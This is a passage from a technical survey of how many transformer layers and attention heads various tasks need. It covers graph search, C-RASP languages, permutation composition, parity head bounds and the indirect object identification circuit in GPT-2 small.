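The cut has to be in the right place. Ye and colleagues trained one-layer models with three different maximum diameters and tested them on pairs of chains:

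| Largest diameter in training | Chains of length 2 | Chains of length 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | learned | failed |
| 3 (the limit for one layer) | learned | learned |
| 4 | struggled | struggled |

These results varied with the edge probability of the training graphs, but a maximum of 3 worked best overall. With a maximum of 2, the models never needed their full reach and did not learn to use it.

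The remedy also worked for the standard two-layer transformer. When Ye and colleagues restricted its 20-node training graphs to a diameter of at most 9, it learned to solve the two ten-node chains it had failed on before and also did better on the two cliques. The restriction removed the graphs with the longest paths, so a lack of long paths in the training data can't have caused the original failure. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* also reports that small transformers learn to search graphs when given the right training distribution.

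However, Ye and colleagues divided the weights into algorithmic and heuristic parts only in disentangled models. For the standard model, they infer from a change in accuracy that the same competition takes place.

Examples beyond the limit also can't explain why adding layers failed to help. If three layers cover 27 edges, no 20-node graph is beyond the limit, because its diameter can't exceed 19. By this account, nothing should have led a three-layer model to keep the shortcut, yet the deeper models also failed on the two chains. Ye and colleagues suggest that models also need training graphs right at their limit, and no 20-node graph reaches the three-layer limit. But random 20-node graphs sometimes contain paths as long as those in the test chains, so it remains unclear why the deeper models didn't learn to handle paths of that length.

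## Ordered blocks and regular languages: depth predicted by logic

The depth limits for chained lookups and graphs come from tracing how far information can travel in each layer. Another way to predict depth is to write the condition that a string must satisfy as a logical formula and count how deeply its parts are nested. Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025), in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, proved that this count gives the exact number of layers needed for one class of transformers. They also tested the prediction on ten languages at ten depths. A language is a set of strings, and a model recognizes it by accepting the strings in the set and rejecting all others.

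### A language that only counts

*Counting Like Transformers* (Yang and Chiang, 2024) introduced C-RASP, a more restricted relative of RASP. A RASP program can select positions by any comparison of queries and keys, but a C-RASP program moves information between positions only by counting. The expression #[φ] is the number of positions, up to and including the current one, where condition φ holds. Programs can add, subtract and compare counts, and combine the results with "and", "or" and "not". For example, #[b] ≥ 1 means that at least one "b" has occurred.

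A condition inside a count can itself contain counts, and the depth of a formula is the largest number of counts nested inside one another. Bracket matching has depth 2:

$$\#[\,(\,] = \#[\,)\,] \quad\text{and}\quad \#\big[\,\#[\,)\,] > \#[\,(\,]\,\big] = 0$$

The first part checks that the string has equally many opening and closing brackets. The second counts the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones and requires that count to be zero. RASP also predicted two layers for this task.

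A transformer can compute each level of nesting in one layer. To test whether #[φ] ≥ C, a head attends evenly to BOS and all positions so far. The value is 1 where φ holds, 0 where it doesn't, and −C at BOS. If φ has held c times by position i, the head's output is

$$\frac{c - C}{i+1}$$

This is negative exactly when the count is too small. The MLP converts the sign into 1 or 0, which the next layer can count.

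Yang and colleagues proved that the correspondence also holds in reverse, so a language has a C-RASP formula of depth k if and only if a k-layer transformer with a causal mask and no positional encodings recognizes it. These transformers round every number to a fixed number of bits, except that they round the sums inside attention only after dividing them. Without this exception, each position's attention weight would round to zero on long inputs. The proof of the reverse direction relies on rounding, which leaves only finitely many possible queries. A formula can therefore treat each query separately and count the positions with each rounded score and value, which adds only one level of nesting per layer.

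The rounding rule affects which logic a transformer matches, and the choice of logic affects the predicted depth. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) shows that transformers with fixed precision also inside attention match only a weaker part of C-RASP. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) gives the example of recognizing a string of exactly 1,000 a's. In a logic that can only express whether something happened at an earlier position, this takes a formula of depth 1,000, which translates to a transformer with 1,000 layers, while a logic with counting needs only depth 1.

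### One more block, one more count

The language L_k contains the strings made of k alternating blocks of a's and b's, starting with a's. The blocks can have any length. For example, "aabb" is in L_2 and "aabba" is in L_3.

To recognize L_3, a program has to find an "a", then a later "b", then a later "a":

$$\#\big[\,a \wedge \#[\,b \wedge \#[a] \ge 1\,] \ge 1\,\big] \ge 1$$

The innermost count looks for an "a", the middle one for a "b" with an "a" before it, and the outermost for an "a" with such a "b" before it. On "aabba" the counts are:

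| | a | a | b | b | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #[a] | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| b's after an "a" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| a's after such a "b" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each additional letter in the pattern adds one level of nested counting. A string is in L_k if it contains the pattern a, b, a, ... of length k but not the pattern b, a, b, ... of length k. The first condition ensures at least k blocks, and the second rules out extra blocks and strings that start with "b". Both patterns have k letters, so a formula of depth k is enough.

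### Why fewer counts fail

The value of a depth-1 formula depends only on how many times each letter occurs and on the last letter. It is therefore the same for "aabb" and "abab", which both have two a's and two b's and end in "b". Only "aabb" is in L_2, so no formula of depth 1 can recognize L_2.

To prove that depth k can't recognize L_(k+1) for larger k, Yang and colleagues assume that such a formula exists and remove its levels one at a time. They draw each string as a path on a grid that goes one step right for every "a" and one step up for every "b". An innermost comparison, such as 2#[a] ≤ 3#[b], is true on one side of a straight line and false on the other. The argument for even k goes as follows:

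1. The formula has finitely many innermost comparisons, so a large enough rectangle on the grid contains a smaller one that none of their lines cross.
2. Consider only strings with a fixed beginning that leads to the smaller rectangle and a fixed ending after it. Inside the rectangle, the innermost comparisons never change, so constants can replace them. In the beginning and ending, their values depend only on the position and the letter totals, so the formula can store them in advance. This removes one level of nesting.
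3. Repeat until the formula has depth 1. By choosing rectangles along the top edge of the previous one, the proof adds only one block to the beginning each time and keeps the ending all a's.

The fixed beginning now has k blocks and ends in b's. Placing "ba" between the beginning and the ending gives k + 1 blocks, while "ab" gives k + 3. The two strings have the same totals and the same last letter, so the depth-1 formula gives the same result for both, although only the first is in L_(k+1). For odd k, the same argument works with a and b swapped.

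### Why prediction needs two layers fewer

In the experiments, the models read strings from L_k and had to predict, after every letter, which symbols could come next. In effect, they had to output 1 if the string could end there and 0 if it couldn't. Yang and colleagues chose this task over accepting or rejecting strings because the latter also requires examples of invalid strings, and the choice of those examples could affect how well a model learns.

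Prediction is easier because every string is valid. The model knows that the first block consists of a's and that there will never be more than k blocks. For L_3, it outputs 1 if the current letter is "a" and a "b" has already occurred, which takes a single count:

$$a \wedge \#[b] \ge 1$$

For L_4, the current letter must be "b", and the prefix must contain a "b" followed later by an "a", which takes two nested counts. In general, the first block needs no check and the current letter identifies the last one, so L_k needs only k − 2 nested counts. Depth k is therefore enough for L_(k+2), but Yang and colleagues prove that it isn't enough for L_(k+3). The strings "aabb" and "abab" again show this limit for one layer, since both are prefixes of strings in L_4 but only "abab" is itself in L_4.

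### The sweep

Yang and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 10 layers, causal masks and no positional encodings on each language from L_3 to L_12. For each language, they generated strings by choosing a length and then placing the switches between letters at random. The training set had 800 strings of 201 to 250 letters, the validation set had another 200 in the same length range, and the test sets had strings of up to 400 letters. They tried widths of 256 and 512 and two learning rates, and trained each model for 25 epochs or until it got every validation string right. A test string counted as correct only if the model was right at every position.

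All ten depths reached 100% on L_3, as predicted. For the other languages, the table gives accuracy around the predicted depth:

| Language | Predicted depth | Two layers fewer | One layer fewer | Predicted depth: accuracy | One layer more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L_4 | 2 | – | 22% | 100% | 100% |
| L_5 | 3 | 11% | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| L_6 | 4 | 8% | 37% | 100% | 98% |
| L_7 | 5 | 20% | 49% | 100% | 100% |
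| L_8 | 6 | 52% | 75% | 95% | 100% |
| L_9 | 7 | 29% | 66% | 95% | 99% |
| L_10 | 8 | 49% | 77% | 96% | 96% |
| L_11 | 9 | 46% | 31% | 96% | 89% |
| L_12 | 10 | 30% | 27% | 62% | – |

With a pass mark of 90%, the cutoff is where the theory predicts for every language from L_3 to L_11. For the longer languages, though, the cutoff depends on the pass mark. At 75%, L_8 needs only five layers and L_10 only seven. At 100%, L_8 needs seven layers, and models of every depth fail on L_9, L_10 and L_11.

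Ten layers are enough for L_12, so the 62% can't come from a lack of depth. Width is also an unlikely cause. According to *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity*, a width of twice the number of variables in a C-RASP program, plus a constant, is enough for that program. The L_12 program needs about three variables for each level of nesting, so a width of less than 100 should be enough.

That leaves training as the likely cause. In 25 epochs, a model processed at most 20,000 strings, counting repeats, whereas each model in the k-hop sweep trained on 3.2 million sequences. Strings with many blocks are also more likely to contain very short ones, which may be easy to miss. If the switches fall at random in a string of 225 letters, about 5% of L_4 strings contain a single-letter block, compared with 46% of L_12 strings. More layers did not always help. On L_11, accuracy fell from 96% with nine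 layers to 89% with ten. Yang and colleagues mention width, the variety of the data and the training of deep models as possible influences.

### What partial accuracy shows

A one-layer model can't solve L_4, yet it got 22% of the strings completely right. It may have done so by guessing from letter totals. Suppose a model always outputs 0 at an "a", and outputs 1 at a "b" once it has seen more than 75 a's. This needs only one count. The rule works whenever the first block has at most 75 a's and the two blocks of a's together have more. If T is the threshold as a share of the string's length, the expected share of correct strings is

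$$3T(1-T)^2$$

The highest value is 44%, at T = 1/3, which is 75 letters in a string of 225. Even at length 400, the same threshold would give about 37% accuracy. Because a rule that ignores the block order can do better than 22%, that score is not evidence that the model had learned part of the order.

Deeper models below the cutoff could combine the two methods, using nested counts for some blocks and totals to guess the rest. This would explain why accuracy often rises before models reach the predicted depth. On L_8, for example, it rises from 19% with three layers to 52% with four, 75% with five and 95% with six. But Yang and colleagues measured only accuracy, so the sweep doesn't show which methods the models used.

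The cutoffs also need not be limits on what the models could represent. The one-layer limit holds at any string length, but for deeper models the theorem concerns strings of unlimited length. At lengths up to 400, three layers can represent every L_k if the numbers are precise enough and the MLPs wide enough:

1. Each position works out its own index from its attention weight on BOS, much as the histogram program works out a count.
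2. Each position attends to the one before it and marks whether the letter has changed.
3. A head counts the marks. The number of blocks is one more than the number of changes.

This is consistent with the theorem, because the method needs more precision as strings get longer. But it means the smallest trained size was well above the smallest representable size for most of these languages. Training may have favoured nested counting, which needs no exact positions and works at any length.

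With ordinary positional encodings, the first of these three layers would be unnecessary. Yang and colleagues also prove a depth hierarchy for transformers with several common positional encodings, using a different family of languages. They left positional encodings out of the experiments because they expected that including them would make the limits appear only on extremely long inputs.

Success at length 400 doesn't guarantee success on longer strings. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* proves that for C-RASP programs of depth 2 or more, no algorithm can take a limit on program size and calculate how long the training strings must be to guarantee the right answer at every length.

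### When depth must grow with length

L_k is a regular language, meaning that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognize it by reading one symbol at a time and updating its state. The depth L_k requires does not depend on the length of the strings. Some regular languages have no C-RASP program of any depth, including those that require a model to track a series of reversible rearrangements. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) give an algorithm that identifies which regular languages have a program. Their tests on 125 languages support using C-RASP to predict whether a transformer will succeed on strings longer than those it was trained on.

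Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, studied such a task, called A5. Each token is one of the 60 even permutations of five objects (those that an even number of swaps can produce). After every token, the model must output the combined effect of all the permutations so far. Under a widely held conjecture in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can do this for inputs of every length.

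Composing a sequence of permutations takes no more than depth that grows with the logarithm of the sequence's length. Permutations can be grouped in any way if their order stays the same, so eight of them become four pairs, then two groups of four, then one group of eight. Doubling the length adds one round, as in pointer doubling. The same method works for every regular language, because each symbol maps the current state of the machine that recognizes the language to its next state.

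Merrill and Sabharwal give two constructions for inputs of length n:

- If the model repeats the same block of layers, each doubling takes eight layers, and nine more layers follow at the end. Because every round uses the same weights, the model has to work out which positions should be combined in each round.
- If every layer can have its own weights, those positions can be built into the layers. The model then needs $4\lceil\log_2 n\rceil + 5$ layers.

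By the second formula, 32 layers are enough for 64 tokens, and 80 layers for 262,144. (The paper gives about 107 and 440,000, which leaves out the rounding up.)

The idea extends beyond regular languages. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer with $2\lceil\log_2 n\rceil + 18$ layers can decide whether two nodes in a graph of n nodes are connected, if the input includes n³ blank padding tokens. *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026) proves that logarithmic depth with padding is also enough for context-free languages, which can contain unlimited nesting. For grammars with a fixed nesting depth, *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues, 2026) constructs transformers whose depth grows linearly with the grammar's.

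### Measuring layers per doubling

Merrill and Sabharwal trained ordinary transformers, without repeated layers, on the A5 task. One series had a width of 512 and 6, 9, 12, 15, 18, 21 or 24 layers. Training directly on long sequences failed, so they started with sequences of length 2 and doubled the length in stages, up to 128 in some runs and 512 in others. For each model they recorded n*, the last position at which accuracy was at least 95%. The best run at each depth gave the fit

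$$\text{layers} = 4.8\,\log_2 n^* - 15.8$$

with an r² of 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Each doubling of the length therefore took 4.8 more layers, between the theoretical coefficients of 4 and 8. Merrill and Sabharwal conclude that the models learned a construction about as efficient as theirs, though perhaps slightly more wasteful.

The slopes are similar, but the total numbers of layers differ. The table compares the fitted line with the paper's construction for layers with their own weights. The last column covers a simpler method in which layer m combines each position's result with the one from $2^{m-1}$ positions earlier.

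| Layers in trained model | Length from the fit | Layers in the paper's construction | Layers at one per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 23 | 25 | 5 |
| 12 | 55 | 29 | 6 |
| 18 | 132 | 37 | 8 |
| 24 | 313 | 41 | 9 |

The simpler method needs positional encodings that let a head attend to a position at an exact distance. Its MLP is small because combining two permutations of five objects takes about 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 hidden units, one for each way an object can move from one place to a second and then to a third.

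The six-layer model is close to this method, and all the trained models use far fewer layers than the paper's construction, so a slope near 4 is weak evidence that they learned that construction. Longer inputs may instead have required more layers because deep models are hard to train on long sequences. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) takes the experiments to suggest that training may need logarithmic depth to simulate some of these machines. The experiments support depth growing with the logarithm of the input length, but they don't prove that each doubling requires a minimum number of layers.

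The best results also came from unequal numbers of runs, with three each at depths 9, 15 and 21, five each at depths 6 and 12, and eight at depth 24. More runs give a better chance of one unusually good result, so the extra runs at depth 24 may have raised n* there and made the slope look smaller than it would with equal numbers.

### Why width is a poor substitute

In the second series, Merrill and Sabharwal kept the depth at 6 and trained models with widths of 128, 256, 512 and 1,024. The best runs gave

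$$n^* = 7.2\,\log_2(\text{width}) - 41.7$$

with an r² of 0.98. Doubling the width added only about seven tokens, from 23 at width 512 to 30 at width 1,024. Doubling the depth from 6 to 12 raised the length from 23 to 55. If the width formula continued to hold, a six-layer model would need a width of nearly 700 trillion to match the 313 tokens that the depth formula gives for 24 layers. Four widths can't justify such a long extrapolation, but they show how quickly the cost rises.

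A layer can't build on its own results, however wide it is, so a model with fewer layers has to combine more permutations at each step. If its MLP does this with a lookup table, the table needs 60² = 3,600 entries for two permutations, 216,000 for three and almost 13 million for four. More efficient methods exist, but Merrill and Sabharwal prove that, under the same conjecture, no fixed-depth transformer can solve the task at every length if its width grows only as a power of the length.

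## Parity: one attention head per input bit

Tracking permutations takes more layers as the input grows. In a one-layer model, the number of heads can set a similar limit, as it does for parity, the task of deciding whether the number of 1s in a string of bits is odd. For "0 1 1 0 1" the answer is 1, because there are three 1s, and flipping any single bit would change the answer. In *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye prove that one attention layer with k heads can compute the parity of k bits but not of k + 1, regardless of the model's width or numerical precision.

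### One ratio per head

The model has one layer and no MLP. It reads n bits followed by a "?" token and gives its answer at the "?". Each head assigns every position a positive weight r, the exponential of the position's attention score. Because the query always comes from "?", r depends only on the position and the bit there. The value at that position favours the answer 0 over 1 by an amount u, which also depends only on the position and the bit.

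A head's output is the weighted average of the u's. Writing $r^j$ and $u^j$ for the numbers that belong to head j, the model's decision depends on

$$\Delta(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{s_j(x)}{d_j(x)}, \qquad s_j(x) = r^j_?\,u^j_? + \sum_{i=1}^n r^j_{i}(x_i)\,u^j_{i}(x_i), \qquad d_j(x) = r^j_? + \sum_{i=1}^n r^j_{i}(x_i)$$

The model outputs 1 if Δ is negative and 0 otherwise. The proof uses only the fact that every term in these sums depends on at most one bit.

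### Why one head cannot compute XOR

The parity of two bits is their XOR, which is 1 when the bits differ. With one head, Δ is a single ratio with a positive denominator, so its sign is the sign of the numerator. The numerator is a constant plus one number for each bit:

$$s(x_1, x_2) = q + f(x_1) + g(x_2)$$

It follows that

$$s(0,0) + s(1,1) = s(0,1) + s(1,0)$$

because both sides equal 2q + f(0) + f(1) + g(0) + g(1). To compute XOR, both terms on the left must be zero or positive, and both terms on the right must be negative. The two sides then can't be equal, so one head can't compute XOR.

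Hsu and Xu (2026) describe a geometric version of this argument in *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation*, and credit it to Viswanathan. Without positional encodings, a head's output vectors for "01" and "10" lie on the line segment between its outputs for "00" and "11", so no linear read-out can put them on one side of a boundary and both ends of the segment on the other.

### The same argument for k heads

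With two heads, Δ is a sum of two ratios with different denominators. Multiplying it by both denominators keeps its sign, because they are positive, and gives

$$F(x) = s_1(x)\,d_2(x) + s_2(x)\,d_1(x)$$

Expanding the products gives terms with two factors, one from each head. Each factor depends on at most one bit, so each term depends on at most two. If the input has three bits, no term depends on all of them.

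We now add up F over all eight inputs, with a plus sign if the number of 1s is even and a minus sign if it is odd. A term that doesn't depend on the third bit has the same value for "010" and "011", but these inputs have opposite signs, so the two contributions cancel. The other inputs pair up in the same way. Every term of F cancels like this, so the signed sum is zero. If the model computed parity correctly, F would be negative on the four odd inputs and at least zero on the even ones, so the signed sum would be positive. Two heads therefore can't compute the parity of three bits.

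With k heads, each term has k factors and misses at least one of k + 1 bits, so the same contradiction follows. The same argument proves the one-layer limit on chained lookups. Rajaraman and colleagues also use it for a task in which the parity of k bits determines which of two later tokens the model must output. That task needs exactly k + 1 heads, so it needs two heads even when k = 1.

### Two heads for two bits

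The matching construction treats all positions alike, so each head's output depends only on c, the number of 1s. For two bits, the heads have these weights and values:

| | Weight of a 0 | Weight of a 1 | Value of a 0 | Value of a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.25 | 1.75 |
| Head 2 | 1 | 2 | −3.875 | −1.6875 |

The total weight is c + 1 in the first head and c + 2 in the second. (The "?" has a value of 0 and a weight small enough to ignore.) When c = 1, for example, the first head outputs (0.5 × 4.25 + 1.5 × 1.75) / 2 = 2.375.

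| Number of 1s | Head 1 | Head 2 | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | −3.875 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.375 | −2.417 | −0.042 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.75 | −1.688 | 0.063 | 0 |

As c increases, the first head's output falls and the second's rises. The first 1 brings about 75% of the first head's total change but only 67% of the second's. The sum therefore drops below zero at c = 1 and comes back above it at c = 2. As a formula,

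$$\Delta(c) = 1 + \frac{3.75}{c+1} - \frac{8.75}{c+2} = \frac{(c-\tfrac12)(c-\tfrac32)}{(c+1)(c+2)}$$

The numerator changes sign between 0 and 1 and again between 1 and 2. For k bits, the construction uses a numerator with k sign changes, one between each pair of neighbouring counts, and splits the fraction into k simpler fractions, one per head.

Hsu and Xu describe another solution for two bits, in which one head computes OR and the other computes AND. This works because XOR is true when OR is true and AND is false.

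### Width and precision

The model's vectors affect its answers only through the dot products of the token vectors with k queries and k read-out directions. Rajaraman and colleagues use this to show that if k heads can compute a function at some width, they can compute it with a width of at most 2k + 1.

Finite precision is always enough too, but the required precision can be high. For ten bits, the construction adds head outputs with magnitudes in the hundreds of thousands that almost cancel, leaving a sum as small as 3 × 10⁻⁸. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so rounding would destroy the answer. Other weights might be less sensitive to rounding, but a proof that ten heads are enough doesn't mean they would work in practice.

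Extra width can't replace a head because each head divides by its own total weight. *Exact Fusion of Softmax Attention Heads Can Require Exponentially Many Atoms* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 12 heads that each read two key-value entries, 24 in total. It proves that a single head needs at least 4,096 entries to give the same summed output for every query. This bound applies to exact copies, and an approximation with only two entries came close when the queries were small.

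### One head for each change of answer

Parity is the extreme case of a more general rule. Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026), in *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention*, consider functions whose answer depends only on the number of 1s. They prove that the minimum number of heads is the number of times the answer changes as the count rises from 0 to n. For four bits:

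| Question | Answers for 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 ones | Heads needed |
|---|---|---|
| Is any bit 1? | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Are more than half 1? | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Are exactly two 1? | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 2 |
| Is the number of 1s odd? | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 4 |

Hsu and Xu independently proved the same rule for models without positional encodings, and Viswanathan and colleagues showed that adding positional encodings doesn't reduce the number of heads needed. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol derived this rule and the other main theorems in about nine and a half hours without human help, and a computer proof checker verified them.

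The rule also shows how little accuracy a model may lose by having too few heads. A one-layer model with nine heads can't compute the parity of ten bits, but it can compute a function that agrees with parity for every count from 0 to 9 and is wrong only when all ten bits are 1. That is one error in 1,024 inputs. With fewer heads, the model can place its changes of answer around five 1s, where most inputs lie. Counting the inputs this gets right shows what accuracy is possible on ten bits:

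| Heads | Accuracy a one-layer model can reach, at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | 62.3% |
| 2 | 74.6% |
| 4 | 91.0% |
| 6 | 98.0% |
| 8 | 99.8% |
| 9 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 100% |

Computing parity exactly requires ten heads, but a sweep with a 90% accuracy threshold could find a cutoff at four. To distinguish eight heads from ten, a sweep would have to detect a difference of 0.2 percentage points. An exact lower bound therefore doesn't imply a sudden jump in accuracy. It also doesn't imply that training will find any of these solutions, which is a separate difficulty for parity.

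### What an MLP changes

The exact count assumes that a linear read-out follows the heads. A more powerful read-out can do part of the work:

| What follows the heads | What the parity of n bits requires |
|---|---|
| Linear read-out | Exactly n heads |
| Polynomial of degree D | Heads × D of at least n |
| Ratio of polynomials of degree at most p | Heads × p of at least n/4 |
| MLP of fixed size | No fixed number of heads is enough at every length |
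| MLP that grows with n | One head is enough |

Hsu and Xu proved the bound for polynomial read-outs, again without positional encodings, and showed that it is tight. Parity on twelve bits needs twelve heads with a linear read-out, four with a polynomial of degree 3, or one with a polynomial of degree 12. For XOR, one head can attend evenly to both bits and output their average, a, which is 0, 1/2 or 1. The polynomial (a − 1/4)(a − 3/4) is negative only when the bits differ, at a = 1/2.

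A transformer can also compute parity with one head and an MLP that implements a zigzag function. The head averages the bits to get c/n, where c is the number of 1s, and the MLP maps this to a high value if c is odd and a low value if c is even. The zigzag has n straight pieces, so one hidden layer needs about n units. As n grows, the MLP gets wider but the number of heads stays at one.

If neither part of the model can grow, one layer fails on long enough inputs. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* proves this using average sensitivity, the average number of bits in an input that would change the answer if flipped individually. Flipping any bit changes parity, so its average sensitivity is n. A fixed-size MLP can compare the heads' ratios in only a fixed number of ways, which limits a one-layer model's average sensitivity to about √n, up to powers of log n. The majority function nearly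 reaches this limit, with an average sensitivity of about 8 on 101 bits, compared with 101 for parity. The proof does not give the length at which a particular model must fail.

*Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity* (Hsu, 2026) proves the bound for ratios of polynomials and extends it to MLPs of width m and depth ℓ, which such ratios can closely approximate. For these MLPs, the number of heads times $m^\ell$ must grow almost in proportion to n. This assumes that ℓ is fixed, the MLP's weights are limited in size, and the gap between the scores for odd and even inputs does not shrink too quickly. A sweep over heads in models with ordinary MLPs can therefore give a cutoff much lower than n without contradicting the exact theorem.

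### What a second layer changes

With two layers, the number of heads no longer has to grow. Chiang and Cholak constructed a transformer with two layers and two heads for strings of any length in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022). On "0 1 1 0 1", it works as follows:

1. A first-layer head averages the bits and gives every position the value c/n, which is 3/5.
2. The first layer's MLP compares this with the position's own value of i/n and marks the position where they are equal, position 3.
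3. In the second layer, one head attends more to odd positions and the other more to even ones. The head for odd positions picks up more of the mark, so the number of 1s is odd.

The first layer converts the count of 1s into a position, so the second layer only has to determine whether that position is odd or even. The difference between the two heads' outputs shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the method tolerates little error on long inputs.

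Together with the one-layer proof, this construction shows that two layers are the minimum. But its positional encoding, i/n, depends on the length of the input, which isn't available in advance to a model that reads from left to right. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) removes this dependence by using three layers, though every position must still be able to attend to the whole input. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* gives a four-layer construction that also works with a causal mask and needs no layer normalization. It too finds the position whose index equals the number of 1s and determines whether that index is odd or even. Nobody has shown that these stricter conditions require more than two layers, so three and four layers are only upper bounds.

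### Most functions need far more heads

No function that depends only on the number of 1s needs more heads than parity, but parity is still cheap compared with most functions of n bits. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that almost all of them need at least on the order of

$$\frac{2^n}{n^2}$$

heads in a single attention-only layer. For 20 bits this is about 2,600, leaving out a constant factor, while parity needs 20.

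The proof counts the functions that k heads can compute. A k-head model's answers depend on at most 4kn + 2k + 1 numbers, which are the weights and values at each position and a threshold. For each input, the answer is the sign of a polynomial in these numbers, of degree at most k + 1. Warren's theorem limits how many combinations of signs such polynomials can produce, so k heads can compute at most $2^{Ckn^2}$ different functions, where C is a constant. There are $2^{2^n}$ functions of n bits, so k must be very large to cover even a small share of them.

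A general construction comes close to this bound with at most $2^n$ heads. It writes the function as a sum of products of bits and uses one head for each product. XOR, for instance, is

$$x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$$

which takes three heads, one more than the minimum. The head for $x_1x_2$ attends almost entirely to "?" if both bits are 1, and otherwise to a bit that is 0. With a value of 1 at "?" and 0 elsewhere, its output is close to the product.

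The counting argument shows that hard functions are common, but it doesn't identify one. Rajaraman and colleagues leave open whether any natural, explicitly defined family of functions needs exponentially many heads.

### When key dimension sets the cutoff

Width can compensate for missing heads in some tasks, though not in the parity theorem. Hsu and Xu consider a layer whose output must let one linear classifier find the smallest number in a list and another find the largest. Two heads can do this with narrow vectors. One head can do it if its value vectors have an entry for every possible number. When the range of numbers is large, the single head's width or precision must grow at least roughly as fast as the square root of the list's length.

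*A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (Adler, 2025) studies a task limited mainly by the total key dimension, the number of heads times the number of entries in each head's keys. The model has to memorize a permutation graph, which links each of m items to exactly one other, and work out which items in any given selection are linked. No item has to attend to more than one target, so the usual reason for having several heads, keeping separate averages apart, doesn't apply.

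Suppose first that the embedding is wide enough to give every item its own entry. One head can then assign each item a random key of 64 entries, each 1 or −1, and a query equal to its target's key. The query's dot product with the target's key is 64, while its dot products with other keys are typically between −8 and 8, so a threshold of 32 usually separates them. The key length needs to grow only in proportion to log m.

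If the embedding has fewer entries than there are items, the items' vectors overlap, and every link a head stores adds noise to the scores of the others. Adler proves that the total key dimension must then grow at least in proportion to

$$\frac{m \log m}{d}$$

where d is the width of the embedding. Halving the embedding width therefore doubles the minimum total key dimension. A construction matches this bound in a simplified model that uses the highest score from any head.

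In Adler's experiments, accuracy jumped within a narrow range of total key dimension, close to where the theory predicts. For the same total, several small heads did better than one large head. Each small head stores fewer links, so its scores are less noisy, and taking the highest score across heads keeps their noise from adding up. If the model added the heads' scores instead, several small heads would be equivalent to one large one. The best number of heads grew in proportion to m/d. Several heads also did better with softmax attention and in a complete one-layer transformer that Adler trained on a retrieval task with fixed GPT-2 embeddings.

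A cutoff in head count can therefore arise because the task needs several separately normalized averages, as parity does, or because it needs more key dimension, which extra heads also supply. A sweep that adds heads of a fixed size increases both the number of averages and the total key dimension. Keeping the total key dimension fixed while varying the number of heads removes total key dimension as an explanation, but Adler's results show that the number of heads can still matter because it changes how much the stored links interfere.

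## Indirect object identification: two heads trained from scratch and a larger circuit in GPT-2 small

Researchers find the number of heads needed for indirect object identification by training small models and seeing which succeed, whereas a proof gives the number that one layer needs for parity. The task is to continue a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the name that occurs once (the indirect object), rather than "John", the name that occurs twice (the subject).

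Wang and colleagues introduced the task in *Interpretability in the Wild* and used it to study GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the logit difference, which is the model's pre-softmax score for the right name minus its score for the other name. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the right name scored higher in 99.3% of them.

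### The circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the output. They ran the model on a normal sentence but replaced what one head sends to a chosen later component with what it sends when the sentence contains three unrelated names. If the logit difference falls, that connection carries information the task needs. The main path has three stages:

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position.
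2. At the last word, "to", four "S-inhibition" heads (S for subject) attend to the second "John" and copy this record into the last position.
3. Three name mover heads, also at "to", use the record in their queries. It steers them away from "John", so they attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

The S-inhibition heads pass on both the repeated name and the position of its first occurrence, and the position has the larger effect. The circuit therefore uses a pointer, like the models trained on chained lookups.

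The circuit also includes previous token heads and induction heads, which find the first "John" by a second route. Two negative name movers lower the score of whatever name they attend to, which Wang and colleagues suggest may limit the loss when the model is wrong. Eight backup name movers take over only when the regular ones are missing. When the researchers knocked out all three regular name movers, the logit difference fell by just 5%. The circuit has 26 heads in all.

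In the faithfulness test, the 26 heads alone kept 87% of the logit difference. A simpler circuit of about 13 heads, without the backup and negative heads, came closer to the full model, with a gap of 0.1 instead of 0.46. Judged by faithfulness alone, the smaller circuit would therefore be better.

The completeness test removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then compares the resulting logit differences. When the removed heads were random sets or whole classes, the 26-head circuit stayed close to the model. But a search for the sets that produce the largest gap found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference. GPT-2 small must contain other components that can do the task but aren't in the circuit.

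To test minimality, the researchers looked for a set of other heads whose removal would make each head matter. All 26 heads passed, though some contributed only about 1% of the original logit difference. The test deliberately keeps redundant parts. If a model ran two identical copies of a circuit, either copy alone would be faithful, yet every head in both would pass. So 26 is the number of heads that take part, and fewer might be enough. The count also excludes the MLPs, which stayed in place throughout. The model failed at the task when Wang and colleagues knocked out every MLP after the first layer.

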